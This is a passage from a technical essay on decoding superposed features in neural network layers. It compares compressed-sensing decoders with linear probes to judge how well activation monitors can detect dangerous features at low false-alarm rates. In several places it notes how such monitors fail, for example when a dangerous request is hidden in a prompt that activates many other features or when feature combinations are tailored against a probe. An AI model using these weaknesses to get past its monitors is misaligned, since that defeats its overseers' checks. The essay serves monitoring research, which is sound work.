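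Decoders without a limit on computation can do much better. According to *Optimal Phase Transitions in Compressed Sensing* (2011), the best possible decoder needs only slightly more dimensions than active features when the active values vary continuously, while in one example the lasso needed about 3.3 times as many. If the values come from a fixed finite set, the best decoder can succeed even as d/n approaches zero, but knowing that set doesn't help the lasso or AMP.

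### Dictionaries that are not Gaussian

The proofs assume Gaussian matrices, but the columns of a trained network's dictionary are not independent random draws. In 2009, Donoho and Tanner tested how much this assumption matters by running 2,948,000 optimisations, which took 6.8 years of processor time. They compared Gaussian matrices with eight other types. Five had independent random entries: zeros and ones, plus and minus ones, and three mixtures of −1, 0 and 1 with different shares of zeros. Two consisted of randomly chosen rows of structured matrices (Fourier and Hadamard), and the last was a sparse binary matrix with the same number of ones in every column. They ran 16 suites, testing each type with signed and with nonnegative values, at sizes from 200 to 1,600 unknowns.

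For all eight types, the points where half the attempts succeeded lay close to the Gaussian curves at the largest size tested for each. Statistical tests rejected the hypothesis that success rates are identical at a given finite size, but the differences shrank as the problems grew. The zone in which success falls from nearly certain to nearly impossible also narrowed in proportion to 1/√n.

Very sparse matrices did noticeably worse at small sizes, partly because some of their columns happened to be linearly dependent. A matrix whose entries are all 1 shows no useful threshold. Donoho and Tanner observe that the matrices they tested share a kind of weak independence. The experiments make it plausible that the threshold holds for many non-Gaussian matrices, but none of the tested matrices has groups of columns that lie much closer to one another than to the rest, as the directions of related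 features in a language model might.

### What noise does to the edge

When y is noisy, no decoder can recover continuous values exactly, so it is more useful to measure how large the estimation error is relative to the noise. In their 2010 paper, Donoho, Maleki and Montanari calculated the lasso's worst-case squared error divided by the noise variance, using the best choice of λ. This ratio is finite below the noiseless ℓ1 threshold and infinite above it, so the threshold is the same with noise as without it.

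It does make the region just below the boundary less useful. Let M be the worst-case average squared error of soft thresholding when the noise variance is 1 and a share k/n of the features is active. At a fixed point of state evolution, the noise variance in each readout is

τ² = σ²/(1 − M/δ).

The threshold is the point where M = δ. For signed features with n = 10⁶ and d = 4,096, the formula gives a worst-case readout variance of about 2.2σ² when k is half the threshold and about 12σ² when k is nine-tenths of it. A layer can therefore give poor estimates even when k is below the threshold.

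Noise also makes a feature's size matter again. At these settings, the best soft threshold is about three standard deviations of the readout noise, so a feature with a value well below that usually disappears from the estimate. The decoder can therefore miss a weakly active dangerous feature even when it recovers the strong features around it.

A layer may also contain many slightly active features, so z is only approximately sparse. Donoho and colleagues cite work by Xu and Hassibi on vectors that differ from a sparse one by a small amount, measured by the sum of absolute values. For these vectors, the same curve bounds the region of stable recovery. But if the weak activity adds up to a large amount, the error it causes is no longer small.

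### All-or-nothing recovery

The thresholds in the (δ, ρ) plane describe particular decoders, mostly with k and d at fixed fractions of n. If a network stores far more features than it has dimensions, both fractions are tiny. *Information theoretic limits of learning a sparse rule* (Luneau, Macris and Barbier, 2020) studies the best possible decoder in the limit where both vanish. This decoder is given A, the noise level, how often features are active and which values they can take, and it has unlimited computing power.

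If every active feature has the same magnitude, the decoder's average squared error has only two possible values in the limit. Above a critical number of dimensions it is zero. Below that number it is as large as it would be if the decoder had not seen y at all. For the linear model y = Az + noise, the critical number is

d* = 2k ln(n/k) / ln(1 + 1/Δ),

where Δ is the noise variance divided by the variance of a coordinate of Az. The formula amounts to a count of information. Specifying which k of n features are active takes about k ln(n/k) units of information (nats), and each noisy coordinate of y supplies at most ½ ln(1 + 1/Δ).

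With n = 10⁶ and d = 4,096, this allows about 670 active features when the noise variance is a tenth of the signal variance, and about 160 when the two are equal. The first number is well above the noiseless ℓ1 limit of 370 because the decoder knows the exact values and can search with unlimited computation. At the higher noise level, no decoder in this model can recover every feature when more than about 160 are active, however much computation it uses. Both numbers come from a formula for infinitely large systems, so they are rough guides for a real layer.

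When active features have several different magnitudes, the error falls in steps as d grows. The decoder recovers the strongest features first, and the weaker ones only after d passes higher thresholds. If a layer has too few dimensions, the decoder can therefore recover the strong features fully while its average error on the weak ones stays as high as if it were guessing.

The proofs restrict how fast k may grow. Luneau and colleagues' proof requires k/n to shrink more slowly than n^(−1/9). For the linear model, they cite earlier work by Reeves and others, which requires k/n to shrink faster than n^(−1/2), so that k stays below about √n. A few hundred active features out of a million would fit the linear model's condition better.

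### Conditions a monitor would have to meet

All these results take the dictionary as given. When a monitor uses an estimated dictionary instead, errors in the directions add to the noise.

The weak threshold also assumes that the set of active features is independent of the geometry of A. In a network, training determines both. A sentence about chemistry activates many chemistry features at once, and if their directions are similar, they interfere more than a random set of the same size would. The strong threshold removes this assumption, but its guarantee still requires a suitably random A. The numbers in the tables are therefore benchmarks for a trained dictionary, and the real limit could be higher or lower.

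Of the threshold's conditions, the choice of decoder is the one a practical monitor is most likely to violate. ℓ1 minimisation and AMP solve a new problem for every activation vector. With n = 10⁶ and d = 4,096, applying A and Aᵀ takes up to about 8 billion multiplications per step, and the decoder needs many steps for each token. A single linear probe needs only 4,096 multiplications per token, but recovering all the active features with fixed linear readouts requires more dimensions for the same k.

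## What a fixed linear readout can recover

A linear probe's score includes interference from other active features, because the probe cannot subtract the features already found on a token as the iterative decoders of compressed sensing can. How many dimensions a layer needs for these scores to be reliable depends mostly on whether they must be right for every combination of active features or only for typical ones.

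### Representation and accessibility

According to the linear representation hypothesis, language models store features as directions in activation space. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, split the hypothesis into two claims. Linear representation is the additive model y = Az. Linear accessibility means that every feature also has a fixed probe direction w_i whose inner product with y gives the feature's value to within some error ε:

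|w_i·y − z_i| < ε.

ℓ1 minimisation needs only linear representation, whereas linear probes need accessibility as well.

The probe's output is w_i·y = Σ_j (w_i·a_j) z_j, so an accurate probe needs w_i·a_i close to 1 and the other coefficients w_i·a_j close to 0. The feature directions can still overlap substantially. If a layer stores only "cat" and "happy", with directions 45 degrees apart, a cat probe perpendicular to the happy direction can recover "cat" exactly. Every feature can have an exact probe as long as the feature directions are linearly independent, but they cannot be once n exceeds d.

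Garg and colleagues also construct large dictionaries in which the features all point in nearly one direction and the probes all point in nearly another, with each probe almost perpendicular to the feature it reads accurately. The construction relies on long vectors. If every a_i and w_i has length close to 1 and the error is small, each probe must point almost along its own feature. Unless researchers know these lengths, the direction of an accurate probe is weak evidence of the direction in which the network stores the feature.

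### Why covering every combination costs k²

Garg and colleagues look for one set of probes that works for every z with at most k nonzero entries, each between −1 and 1. They prove two bounds for a fixed ε (they write m for n):

- d = O(k² log n) dimensions are sufficient, if the designer may choose the dictionary.
- d = Ω((k²/log k) · log(n/k)) dimensions are necessary, whatever the dictionary and the probes.

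O means that some constant multiple of the expression is enough, and Ω means that at least some constant multiple is necessary. The lower bound holds when n > 5k³/ε². For a fixed k, the number of features can grow exponentially with d under both a linear readout and ℓ1 minimisation. The two methods differ in how the required dimension grows with k, and ℓ1 minimisation needs only about k log(n/k) dimensions.

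The sufficient bound comes from nearly orthogonal vectors. Suppose that all the feature directions have length 1, that any two have an inner product smaller than ε/k in absolute value, and that each feature's direction also serves as its probe. At most k active features interfere with a readout, each contributing less than ε/k, so the total error stays below ε. Random vectors with entries ±1/√d have small enough overlaps if d is large. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent random terms, a given pair has an overlap above μ with probability at most 2exp(−dμ²/2). There are fewer than n²/2 pairs, so with

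d = (2/μ²)(2 ln n + ln(1/δ))

the probability that any pair exceeds μ is at most δ. Setting μ = ε/k produces the factor k². The allowance for each pair shrinks as 1/k, but the overlaps of random vectors shrink only as 1/√d.

The necessary bound is harder to prove because the probes may differ from the feature directions. The coefficients w_i·a_j form an n × n matrix whose diagonal entries must be close to 1 and whose rank is at most d. Noga Alon proved that an n × n matrix with ones on the diagonal and off-diagonal entries smaller than μ has rank at least of order ln n/(μ² ln(1/μ)). If d is too small, some off-diagonal coefficient must therefore exceed ε/k.

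One such coefficient is not a problem by itself, because k of them have to add up before the error reaches ε. Garg and colleagues therefore draw a graph that joins two features whenever the probe of one picks up more than ε/k from the other. Alon's theorem shows that every group of n/(4k + 1) features contains at least one edge. Turán's theorem gives the minimum number of edges in such a graph, which is large enough that some probe must pick up more than ε/k from at least 2k other features. At least k of these interfere with the same sign. If those k features are active together, the probe's error exceeds ε even though its own feature is absent.

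### What a bias and a nonlinearity change

A monitor often only has to detect whether a feature is present. Garg and colleagues prove a second version of their result for this case, where each feature is either 0 or 1 and the score w_i·y must exceed a threshold t_i exactly when feature i is active. The lower bound on the number of dimensions has the same form. They state the bound for k < √n, but the rank theorem in their proof requires roughly 4k³ < n.

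The result also covers readouts of the form σ(w_i·y + b_i), where σ is an increasing function. Neither the bias nor σ can reverse the order in which w_i·y ranks two activation vectors, so if such a readout is positive exactly when the feature is present, a plain threshold on w_i·y also detects the feature. A standard SAE computes each latent this way, and Vompa (2026) concludes in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* that the SAE's encoder has the limits of a linear readout. To exceed these limits, a decoder has to use several readouts together, as the iterative decoders do.

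A nonlinearity can still make the estimated values much more accurate. Shi and colleagues compare decoders by R², the share of a feature's variance that the estimate explains. Take the earlier pair of on/off features that share one dimension in opposite directions, so that y = z₁ − z₂, and let each be active independently with probability p. The covariance between z₁ and y is p(1 − p), and the variance of y is 2p(1 − p), so the best linear estimate of z₁ has R² = 1/2 however rare the features are. This estimate must rise as much from y = −1 to y = 0 as from y = 0 to y = 1, although z₁ is usually zero at both −1 and 0. The estimate ReLU(y) is wrong only when both features are active, which happens with probability p². Its R² is therefore 1 − p/(1 − p), which is about 0.99 at p = 0.01 and approaches 1 as the features become rarer.

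The linear score y detects when a feature is active much better than expected from its R². ReLU(y) exceeds 1/2 exactly when y does, so thresholding either at 1/2 gives the same decisions. At p = 0.01, y detects the first feature with an AUROC of 0.995.

### A floor under linear error

Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, derive a limit that does not depend on k. Scale the probes so that w_i·a_i = 1 for every feature. The average of (w_i·a_j)² over all pairs i ≠ j is then at least

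(n − d)/(d(n − 1)).

This floor is the square of the Welch bound, but it applies to the average pair and to any choice of probes. The proof uses the matrix of coefficients, which has rank at most d and a diagonal that sums to n. The square of the diagonal's sum is at most d times the sum of all the squared entries, so the squared entries sum to at least n²/d. Subtracting the n diagonal ones and dividing by the number of pairs gives the floor.

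With a million features in 4,096 dimensions, the typical coefficient is therefore at least 0.0156. Better training cannot lower it for all the probes at once, although it can make a single probe respond less to common features.

Linear estimates of the values thus always contain some error when n exceeds d, but a threshold can still identify the active features exactly. For example, when each of the three colours in a plane is fully on or off and at most two are on, the red probe scores 1 or 1/2 if red is on and 0, −1/2 or −1 if it is off. The score can differ from the amount of red by as much as 1, but a threshold of 1/4 always correctly separates red on from red off.

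Threshold recovery needs active features to have a minimum strength, so the red probe fails on half-strength red mixed with full green. Borobia and colleagues show that if active values can be arbitrarily small, no threshold classifies every input correctly, because an almost inactive feature looks like an absent one.

For on/off features and a known dictionary, a linear programme determines exactly how many features can be active before a threshold probe for a given feature fails. The programme for feature i calculates a number κ_i, and some threshold probe reads that feature correctly for every combination of up to s active features exactly when κ_i > s. The programme searches for a weighted average of activation vectors with the feature that equals a weighted average of vectors without it. If it finds one, any linear score gives both averages the same value, so no threshold can separate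 the two groups. When the number of features n exceeds d + 1, where d is the dimension of the activation vectors, such equal averages exist for some feature once more than about d/2 features can be active, whatever the dictionary.

### A million features, a hundred active

In an example from *Stop Probing, Start Coding* with n = 10⁶ features, of which k = 100 are active, nonlinear recovery requires about 920 dimensions and linear recovery requires about 20,000. A typical width of 4,096 would then be ample for a sparse decoder but far too small for linear probes.

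The two figures are k ln(n/k) and (k²/ln k) ln(n/k), with the unknown constants set to one, so they indicate only orders of magnitude. By the weak-threshold formula, ℓ1 minimisation needs about 1,300 dimensions for signed features, so 920 would be too few. The theorem behind the linear figure does not cover this case, because its condition would require ε to exceed 2.2, and a probe that always returns zero has an error of at most 1. The sufficient bound doesn't help either, because with ε = 1/2 and a 1 per cent chance of failure, the random construction needs about 2.6 million dimensions, which is more than the number of features.

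Combining the floor with a criterion from Ivanitskiy and colleagues gives a firmer number. They study on/off features and probes that point along the features' own directions, but the same reasoning applies to any probes scaled so that w_i·a_i = 1. An absent feature scores highest when the k features with the largest positive coefficients are active, and a present feature scores lowest when the k − 1 features with the most negative coefficients are also active. A threshold can separate these two cases only if the absolute values of those 2k − 1 coefficients sum to less than 1.

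All the remaining coefficients must then be smaller than 1/(k − 1), so the squared coefficients of one probe add up to less than 1 + (n − 1)/(k − 1)². By the floor, they add up to at least n/d − 1 for the average probe. Both conditions can hold only if

d > n / (2 + (n − 1)/(k − 1)²).

For a million features with 100 active, this gives about 9,600 dimensions. A layer of 4,096 dimensions therefore cannot have linear probes that are right for every combination of 100 active features, however the network arranges its features. At that width, no arrangement could allow more than 65 active features.

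The equiangular tight frame, in which every pair of directions overlaps by exactly the Welch minimum, is the best arrangement that Ivanitskiy and colleagues solve exactly. When n is much larger than d, it allows every combination of up to about √d/2 active features. If such frames exist at these sizes, one with 4,096 dimensions could handle 32 active features, and 100 would need about 38,000 dimensions. The figure of 20,000 is plausible for the best possible dictionary because it lies between 9,600 and 38,000.

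### Typical and worst-case active sets

These requirements are so high because they must hold even for the most harmful combination of features for each probe. In a random dictionary with a million features in 4,096 dimensions, a probe along one feature's direction typically has its score moved by about 0.16 by a hundred other features chosen at random. The hundred with the largest positive overlaps would move it by about 6, and eight of them are enough to push the score of an absent feature past 1/2. Interference grows as √k for a random active set and roughly in proportion to k for the worst one.

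Vompa's theorem covers the random case by choosing the active set first and the feature directions afterwards. If the directions are random and there is no noise, all n readouts have errors below ε with probability at least 1 − δ when

d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2n/δ).

The number of dimensions is now proportional to k. For 100 active features, ε = 1/2 and δ = 1 per cent, about 15,300 dimensions suffice, compared with 2.6 million to cover every combination. The theorem allows a dictionary to fail on some active sets, as long as few dictionaries fail on any given set. Vompa also ran 40,000 simulated trials at each of many settings, with up to 4,096 features in 512 dimensions. An estimate based on normal distributions came close to the observed failure rate when failures were rare.

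In a trained network, however, the dictionary is fixed and the active features change from token to token. Ivanitskiy and colleagues study this case for dictionaries whose directions overlap little and are spread evenly over the space. They set each threshold halfway between the readout values for an absent and a present feature, adjusted for the average interference. If features are active independently, the thresholded readouts identify the whole active set with high probability for k up to order d/log n. If the readouts must succeed on every active set, the limit falls to order √d. A random Gaussian dictionary has a slightly weaker guarantee, of order √(d/log n).

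Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, find the exact constant for large Gaussian dictionaries. The k features are active with value 1, the probes point along the features' own directions, and all of them share the best common threshold. Interference in each readout then behaves almost like normal noise with standard deviation √(k/d). The lowest of the k present readouts falls about √(2 ln k) standard deviations below 1, and the highest of the n − k absent ones rises about √(2 ln(n − k)) standard deviations above 0. A threshold fits between them if

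d > k(√(2 ln k) + √(2 ln(n − k)))².

For 100 active features out of a million, this is about 6,900 dimensions. For finite sizes, Li and colleagues replace the square roots with exact normal quantiles, which lowers the figure to about 5,000. Linear readouts therefore need about four or five times as many dimensions as ℓ1 minimisation in this example. But when ln k is much smaller than ln n, both requirements approach 2k ln n.

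For a random dictionary with n = 10⁶ and d = 4,096, the largest numbers of active features are approximately:

| Decoder | Almost every active set | Every active set |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 minimisation, signed features | 370 | below 150 |
| Thresholded linear readouts, on/off features | 60 to 80 | 7 |

Sparse decoding thus has an advantage of about fivefold for typical inputs and perhaps as much as twentyfold for the worst ones. Whether linear probes are adequate depends largely on which inputs matter to the operator. An operator may be able to tolerate failures on a tiny share of active sets in ordinary traffic but not under attack, although even an attacker can produce only the combinations of active features that arise from actual text.

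Features that often occur together can have similar directions, so that each raises the other's readout when both are present. Vompa gives the example of "Christmas" and "December". This overlap makes a probe more accurate on familiar combinations but less accurate on unusual ones, such as Christmas in July. A rare dangerous state may be an unusual combination of familiar features.

Li and colleagues also study pairwise probes, each of which adds the directions of two features and should fire only when both are active. For these probes to get every pair right on a typical active set, a layer needs k(3√(2 ln k) + √(2 ln(n − k)))² dimensions, or about 20,600 in the same example. Reading each feature with its own threshold and then combining the answers needs only the 6,900 dimensions for single features. If the active set may depend on the dictionary, the requirement for pairwise probes with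 a fixed threshold returns to order k² log n.

### Dictionaries from trained models

Borobia and colleagues measured how 40 published weight matrices compare with random dictionaries of the same shape. Twenty-four were SAE decoders, and 16 were layers of a small language model that write their output back into the activation vector. For each matrix, they calculated the interference that remains with the best possible linear probes. For feature i, the squared coefficients of the best probe add up to 1/h_i − 1, where

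h_i = a_iᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹a_i

is called the leverage of the feature. The leverages always add up to d, and the average interference reaches the floor only when they are all equal.

Squared interference in the random dictionaries was within 0.05 per cent of the floor. In all 40 published matrices it was above the floor, by between 0.6 and 20 per cent. An excess of 20 per cent makes the typical interference only about 10 per cent larger, but the excess is uneven, and features with low leverage have much more of it than average. When enough features are active, at least one feature is certain to have no working threshold probe. That number was between 13 and 45 in the published matrices, and in every case it was 4 to 40 lower than in the matching random dictionary.

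The unevenness seems to come from what the model has learned. SAEs trained with the same recipe on a randomly initialised copy of one model had dictionaries within 0.7 per cent of the floor at all ten layers tested, though this comparison covers only one pair of models. Being close to the floor does not show that a dictionary is good. A dictionary that repeats the same d orthogonal directions several times reaches the floor exactly, but no decoder can distinguish features with identical directions.

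The training loss can matter far more than these differences. Borobia and colleagues trained 400 small networks with up to 400 dimensions. With an L² loss, the average squared interference was 19 to 32 times the floor, and at least one feature had no reliable threshold probe, even when only one feature was active. With an L⁴ loss, which penalises large errors more heavily, the interference was within 0.02 per cent of the floor, and the number of features that could be active with probes still reliable rose from about 4 to 10 as the networks became wider. Language models are trained with a different loss and task, so these results show a possible cause of poor linear access but not how common it is.

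The limits of 13 to 45 active features are worst cases for the feature that is hardest to read. But with as many latents active as the SAEs normally use, even the random dictionaries fail this test for nearly every feature.

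## Detecting one chosen feature at a low false-alarm rate

ℓ1 minimisation fails as a decoder if it gets any feature wrong. An operator who wants to know whether a model is helping with a cyberattack has a narrower interest, and does not care if the decoder is also wrong about whether the text mentions a Thursday. Elhage and colleagues pointed out this mismatch when they compared their toy networks with compressed sensing, whose phase changes concern the entire vector rather than one component. For one feature and one linear probe, the calculation is short and its result has no sharp edge.

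### Signal and interference in one score

The calculation is idealised. Suppose that the feature directions are random unit vectors, that the monitor knows the direction a_i of its target feature, and that k other features are active, each with value 1. Let a, without a subscript, be the value of the target feature when it is active. Without noise, the probe's score is then

a_i·y = a + Σ_j a_i·a_j,

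where the sum runs over the k other active features. When the target is absent, only the sum remains.

The overlap of two random unit vectors in d dimensions has mean 0 and variance 1/d. The interference is the sum of k independent overlaps, so its variance is k/d and its standard deviation is √(k/d). With dozens of terms, the sum is close to normal. Li and colleagues prove that for Gaussian dictionaries and a given activation vector y, the readout of an absent feature is exactly normal with standard deviation ‖y‖/√d. When k unit-strength features are active, ‖y‖² is close to k, so this standard deviation is close to √(k/d).

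Let z_α be the level that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α. A threshold at z_α√(k/d) gives a false-alarm rate of α. To keep the share of missed cases at or below β, the target's value must exceed this threshold by at least z_β√(k/d). Together these give

a ≥ (z_α + z_β)√(k/d), or k ≤ d·a²/(z_α + z_β)².

For a false-alarm rate of one in a million and a recall of 95 per cent, the two quantiles are about 4.75 and 1.64, and the square of their sum is about 41. A layer with 4,096 dimensions then tolerates about 100 other active features if a = 1. If a = 0.5 it tolerates about 25, because halving the target's value divides the limit by four. With the false-alarm rate held at one in a million, recall changes with k as follows:

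| Other active features | Recall at a = 1 | Recall at a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | above 99.9% | 95% |
| 50 | above 99.9% | 41% |
| 100 | 95% | 6% |
| 200 | 41% | 0.6% |
| 400 | 6% | 0.08% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.01% |

With 1,000 other features active, the probe misses nearly every case at such a strict threshold, even when the feature is at full strength. The score still contains plenty of information about the feature. Its AUROC would be 0.92, and at a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent the probe would catch about 65 per cent of cases.

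Better-arranged directions would hardly change these figures. Borobia and colleagues derived a floor on interference for linear readouts. If all features are active equally often and independently, this floor implies that the interference variance, averaged over all probes, is at least about k/d − k/n. With a million features in 4,096 dimensions, that is only 0.4 per cent below k/d. They also measured squared interference in SAEs for Qwen3-8B, and found it was 20 per cent above the floor at layer 17 and 2 per cent above it at the last layer. At those averages, the limit of 100 would fall to about 83 at layer 17 and 98 at the last layer.

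A probe can beat the random-direction figure when some features are active much more often than others. Suppose 50 of the 100 interfering features always come from a pool of 500 common ones. A probe orthogonal to all 500 loses about 6 per cent of its response to the target but removes half the interference variance, which raises recall from 95 per cent to above 99.9 per cent. Training on enough harmless examples can produce such a probe without anyone having to identify the common features.

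### Why there is no edge

For a given false-alarm rate, recall changes smoothly with a and with the ratio ρ = k/d. Recall falls from 95 per cent to 5 per cent as k rises from 100 to about 420. In a network with ten times as many dimensions, k would have to rise from 1,000 to about 4,200 for the same fall, so the transition is just as gradual, but the transition for recovering the whole vector narrows as the problem grows. The total number of features n affects the single-feature condition only through the number that are active.

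A sharp threshold appears when linear readouts must recover every feature, because the false-alarm rate α must then be about 1/n and the miss rate β about 1/k. For n = 10⁶ and k = 100, the condition gives about 5,000 dimensions, as does Li and colleagues' finite-size formula. As n and k grow, the required quantiles also grow, and a smaller relative change in d is enough to go from many errors to none. For one feature with fixed error rates, the quantiles don't change, so the threshold doesn't sharpen in this way.

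In the same example, monitoring a single feature with 95 per cent recall and a false-alarm rate of one in a million takes about 4,100 dimensions. Ignoring the other 999,999 features saves less than a fifth of the dimensions, because a false-alarm rate of one in a million is about as strict as allowing one false positive across a million features. The saving is much larger if the operator can accept more false alarms.

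### What a low base rate requires

How many false alarms are acceptable depends on how rare the dangerous cases are. Suppose that one case in a million is dangerous and that a monitor flags one harmless case in a thousand. Even with perfect recall, about a thousand false alarms then accompany each true one. For the idealised probe with a = 1, d = 4,096 and 95 per cent recall, the trade-off is:

| False-alarm rate | Largest number of other active features | False alarms per true alarm |
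|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 260 | 10,500 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 183 | 1,050 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 142 | 105 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 117 | 11 |
| 1 in a million | 100 | 1 |
| 1 in 10 million | 87 | 0.1 |

Making the false-alarm rate 100,000 times lower reduces the tolerated interference by only two-thirds, because the tail of a normal distribution falls off very quickly. If the real tail falls more slowly, the reduction is larger. An operator who checks the false-alarm rate directly needs about three million independent harmless cases without a false alarm to be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below one in a million. The rates in the table are per reading, and a monitor that scores every token takes many readings of each conversation.

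### When the tail is heavier than normal

The normal tail does not require Gaussian directions. Li and colleagues showed that, when d is much larger than k, the leading term in the error probability of their pairwise probes is the same for any dictionary with independent entries from a fixed light-tailed distribution. But the entries of a trained dictionary are not independent, and harmless inputs differ in which features they activate and how strongly.

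Ivanitskiy and colleagues bound the tail for a fixed dictionary whose features switch on independently. If the directions are unit vectors spread evenly over the space, the probability that interference differs from its average by more than t is at most

2 exp(−(t²/2)/(k/d + μt/3)),

where μ is the largest overlap between any two directions. With 100 active features in 4,096 dimensions, the threshold for a false-alarm rate of one in a million is t = 0.74. At this threshold the bound is about 1 in 9,000 if no overlap exceeds the Welch floor for a million features, and about 1 in 140 if overlaps can reach 0.1. The true rates may be far lower, but a guarantee of one in a million needs stronger assumptions than these.

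When the active features have unequal values z_j, the variance of the interference is Σz_j²/d instead of k/d, so one feature with value 5 adds as much variance as 25 features with value 1. If ten of 100 active features have value 5 and the rest have value 1, the sum of squares is 340 instead of 100. If the operator then raises the threshold to keep the false-alarm rate at one in a million, recall for a target with value 1 falls from 95 per cent to 10 per cent.

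Inputs with unusually many active features are a bigger problem for a fixed threshold. Suppose that 99 per cent of harmless inputs have 100 active features and 1 per cent have 400. The threshold of 0.74 now produces about 88 false alarms per million inputs, nearly all from that 1 per cent. Raising the threshold to 1.16 restores the intended false-alarm rate, but 1.16 is above the target feature's own value, so recall on ordinary inputs drops to 15 per cent.

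The exact law of Li and colleagues suggests a remedy. The monitor can raise its threshold in proportion to the length ‖y‖, which indicates the scale of the interference. This is equivalent to setting a threshold on cosine similarity, the score divided by the lengths of y and a_i. In 4,096 dimensions, that threshold would be about 0.074. Recall returns to about 95 per cent on ordinary inputs but is only about 6 per cent on the busy ones. An attacker who knew this could try to hide a dangerous request in a prompt that activates many other features.

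Scaling by length does not correct for features whose directions overlap the target's. Suppose that harmless inputs each have about 100 active features, and that 1 per cent of these inputs contain a harmless feature that overlaps the target by 0.3. This feature shifts the score by 0.3 when active, which raises the overall false-alarm rate from 1 to about 24 per million. A higher threshold can bring the rate back to 1 per million, but recall falls to 78 per cent. Tilting the probe to make it orthogonal to the harmless feature instead gives a recall of 91 per cent, because the tilt increases the remaining interference by only 5 per cent. The operator needs examples of the harmless feature to find the right tilt.

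Elhage and colleagues warn that cosine similarity to known examples of deceptive behaviour can mislead, because superposition gives unrelated features positive overlaps. In their toy networks, features that occur together often had orthogonal directions. Interference on familiar combinations is then smaller than √(k/d), so a threshold set on ordinary text may be too low for unusual combinations. If an attacker can tailor the combination to the probe, the worst-case bounds of Garg and colleagues apply instead.

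Inputs too rare to appear in a test can still account for most of the average error count. Li and colleagues simulated a probe for every pair of features in an extremely large dictionary. All 4,096 simulated draws were free of errors, yet the calculated average was about 2.8 × 10¹⁹ errors per draw. Probes that share a feature fail together, so one extremely rare draw can contain an enormous number of errors. An operator who runs many related monitors could see a milder form of the same pattern, with long periods without false alarms and then many at once.

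### Signals too weak to locate

An operator may want to know whether any feature on a list of dangerous ones is active, without needing to know which. *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* describes a similar problem with covert radio signals. The coordinate that would carry the signal is known in cooperative detection but not in noncooperative detection.

If only one dangerous feature is active at a time, not knowing which one makes surprisingly little difference to detection. A monitor with 1,000 candidate features can keep its total false-alarm rate at or below one in a million by limiting each feature's rate to one in a billion. At 95 per cent recall and a = 1, this stricter limit reduces the number of other active features that a layer of 4,096 dimensions can tolerate from 100 to 70.

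If several dangerous features are active together, their combined effect may be detectable even when each is too weak to identify. In the standard model, n readouts have normal noise with standard deviation σ, and a few also contain a signal of size σ√(2r ln n). *The Pivotal Information Criterion* (2026) describes a detection boundary in r, below which recovery is hopeless, and compares it with the phase transition in compressed sensing. *Global testing under sparse alternatives* (2010) finds the same boundary for linear regression with predictors that are not too correlated, and shows that below it every test is essentially no better than a coin toss.

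Identifying which readouts contain signals requires stronger signals than detecting that some do. In an example from *Fundamental Limits of Exact Support Recovery in High Dimensions* (2018), a sample three times as large as detection requires is enough to find most of the signals with few false discoveries, and one nine times as large is enough to identify the set exactly. These ratios correspond to n^(1/4) signals among n readouts. With a million readouts, that is about 32 signals, and each must be about 2.6 standard deviations in size for detection, 4.6 for approximate recovery and 7.9 for exact recovery. These values are approximate because the theory is for the limit of large n.

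A statistic called higher criticism reaches the detection boundary. For each readout, it calculates the probability of a value at least that high by chance, then looks for a threshold below which there are more of these probabilities than expected. It doesn't require knowing the number or strength of the signals in advance. But even a harmless input activates many features in a network, so the operator would have to know the directions of the dangerous features and restrict the test to their readouts. If only one dangerous feature is active, the test has no other signals to combine with it.

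Pooling works even better when the designer controls the measurements. In *Detecting a Vector Based on Linear Measurements*, Arias-Castro (2011) uses noisy measurements in chosen directions to test whether a vector is zero. If its S nonzero entries are all positive and equal, repeatedly measuring the sum of all entries is close to optimal and can detect values a factor of S smaller than those needed to locate the entries. With mixed signs, random measurements achieve a factor of √S. A trained network's feature directions aren't chosen this way, but a probe can still pool them. Suppose that 16 dangerous features tend to fire together, each with value 1/4. A probe for one of them tolerates only 6 other active features at the strict error rates used above. A probe along the sum of the 16 directions, scaled to unit length, scores about 1 and tolerates 100 others.

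### When a nonlinear decoder helps

Radio engineers have studied a closely related problem, in which many users transmit at once and a receiver must recover one user's message. Each user has a random signature, which corresponds to a feature direction. Guo and Verdú, in *Randomly Spread CDMA*, find that in a large system, even with a complicated nonlinear receiver, each user's channel is equivalent to one with simple Gaussian noise. This noise consists of the external noise plus the receiver's remaining errors about the other users. The predicted distribution fitted well even in simulations with only eight users.

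As in state evolution, the effective noise variance τ² for features is the external variance σ² plus n/d times the average squared error per feature. A linear probe along the target's direction in effect estimates every other feature as zero. With k active features of value 1, the average squared error is k/n, so τ² = σ² + k/d. A decoder that estimates the other features well makes the second term smaller. The condition for detecting the target is the same as before, with τ in place of √(k/d).

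AMP can have much higher recall than a linear probe. With a million features in 4,096 dimensions, σ = 0.1 and 185 active features (half the ℓ1 limit), a linear probe with a false-alarm rate of one in a million detects a target of value 1 in about 31 per cent of cases. The worst-case noise variance for AMP is 2.2σ², which gives a recall of at least 98 per cent. At nine-tenths of the limit, the worst-case variance rises to 12σ², and AMP's guaranteed recall is only 3 per cent, compared with 7 per cent for the linear probe. AMP may do better than its guarantee there, but the theory no longer shows that it outperforms the probe.

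*Necessary and Sufficient Conditions on Sparsity Pattern Recovery* (Fletcher, Rangan and Goyal, 2008) concludes that, when noise is low, the lasso's main advantage over a simpler method is its ability to find weak features among strong ones. The simpler method selects the k features with the largest absolute linear readouts. At low noise, it needs at most 4/m times as many dimensions as the lasso to identify the whole active set, where m is the squared value of the weakest active feature divided by the average squared value of the active features. If the weakest feature's squared value is a tenth of the average, the simpler method needs at most 40 times as many dimensions. For both methods, the number of dimensions needed grows as k ln(n − k).

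A decoder can provide much of this benefit without recovering every feature. In the earlier example with ten features of value 5 and ninety of value 1, the ten strong features cause about three-quarters of the interference variance. Each stands about 17 standard deviations above the interference, so a monitor could identify them easily. Subtracting them almost exactly would raise recall for a target of value 1 from 10 per cent to about 98 per cent.

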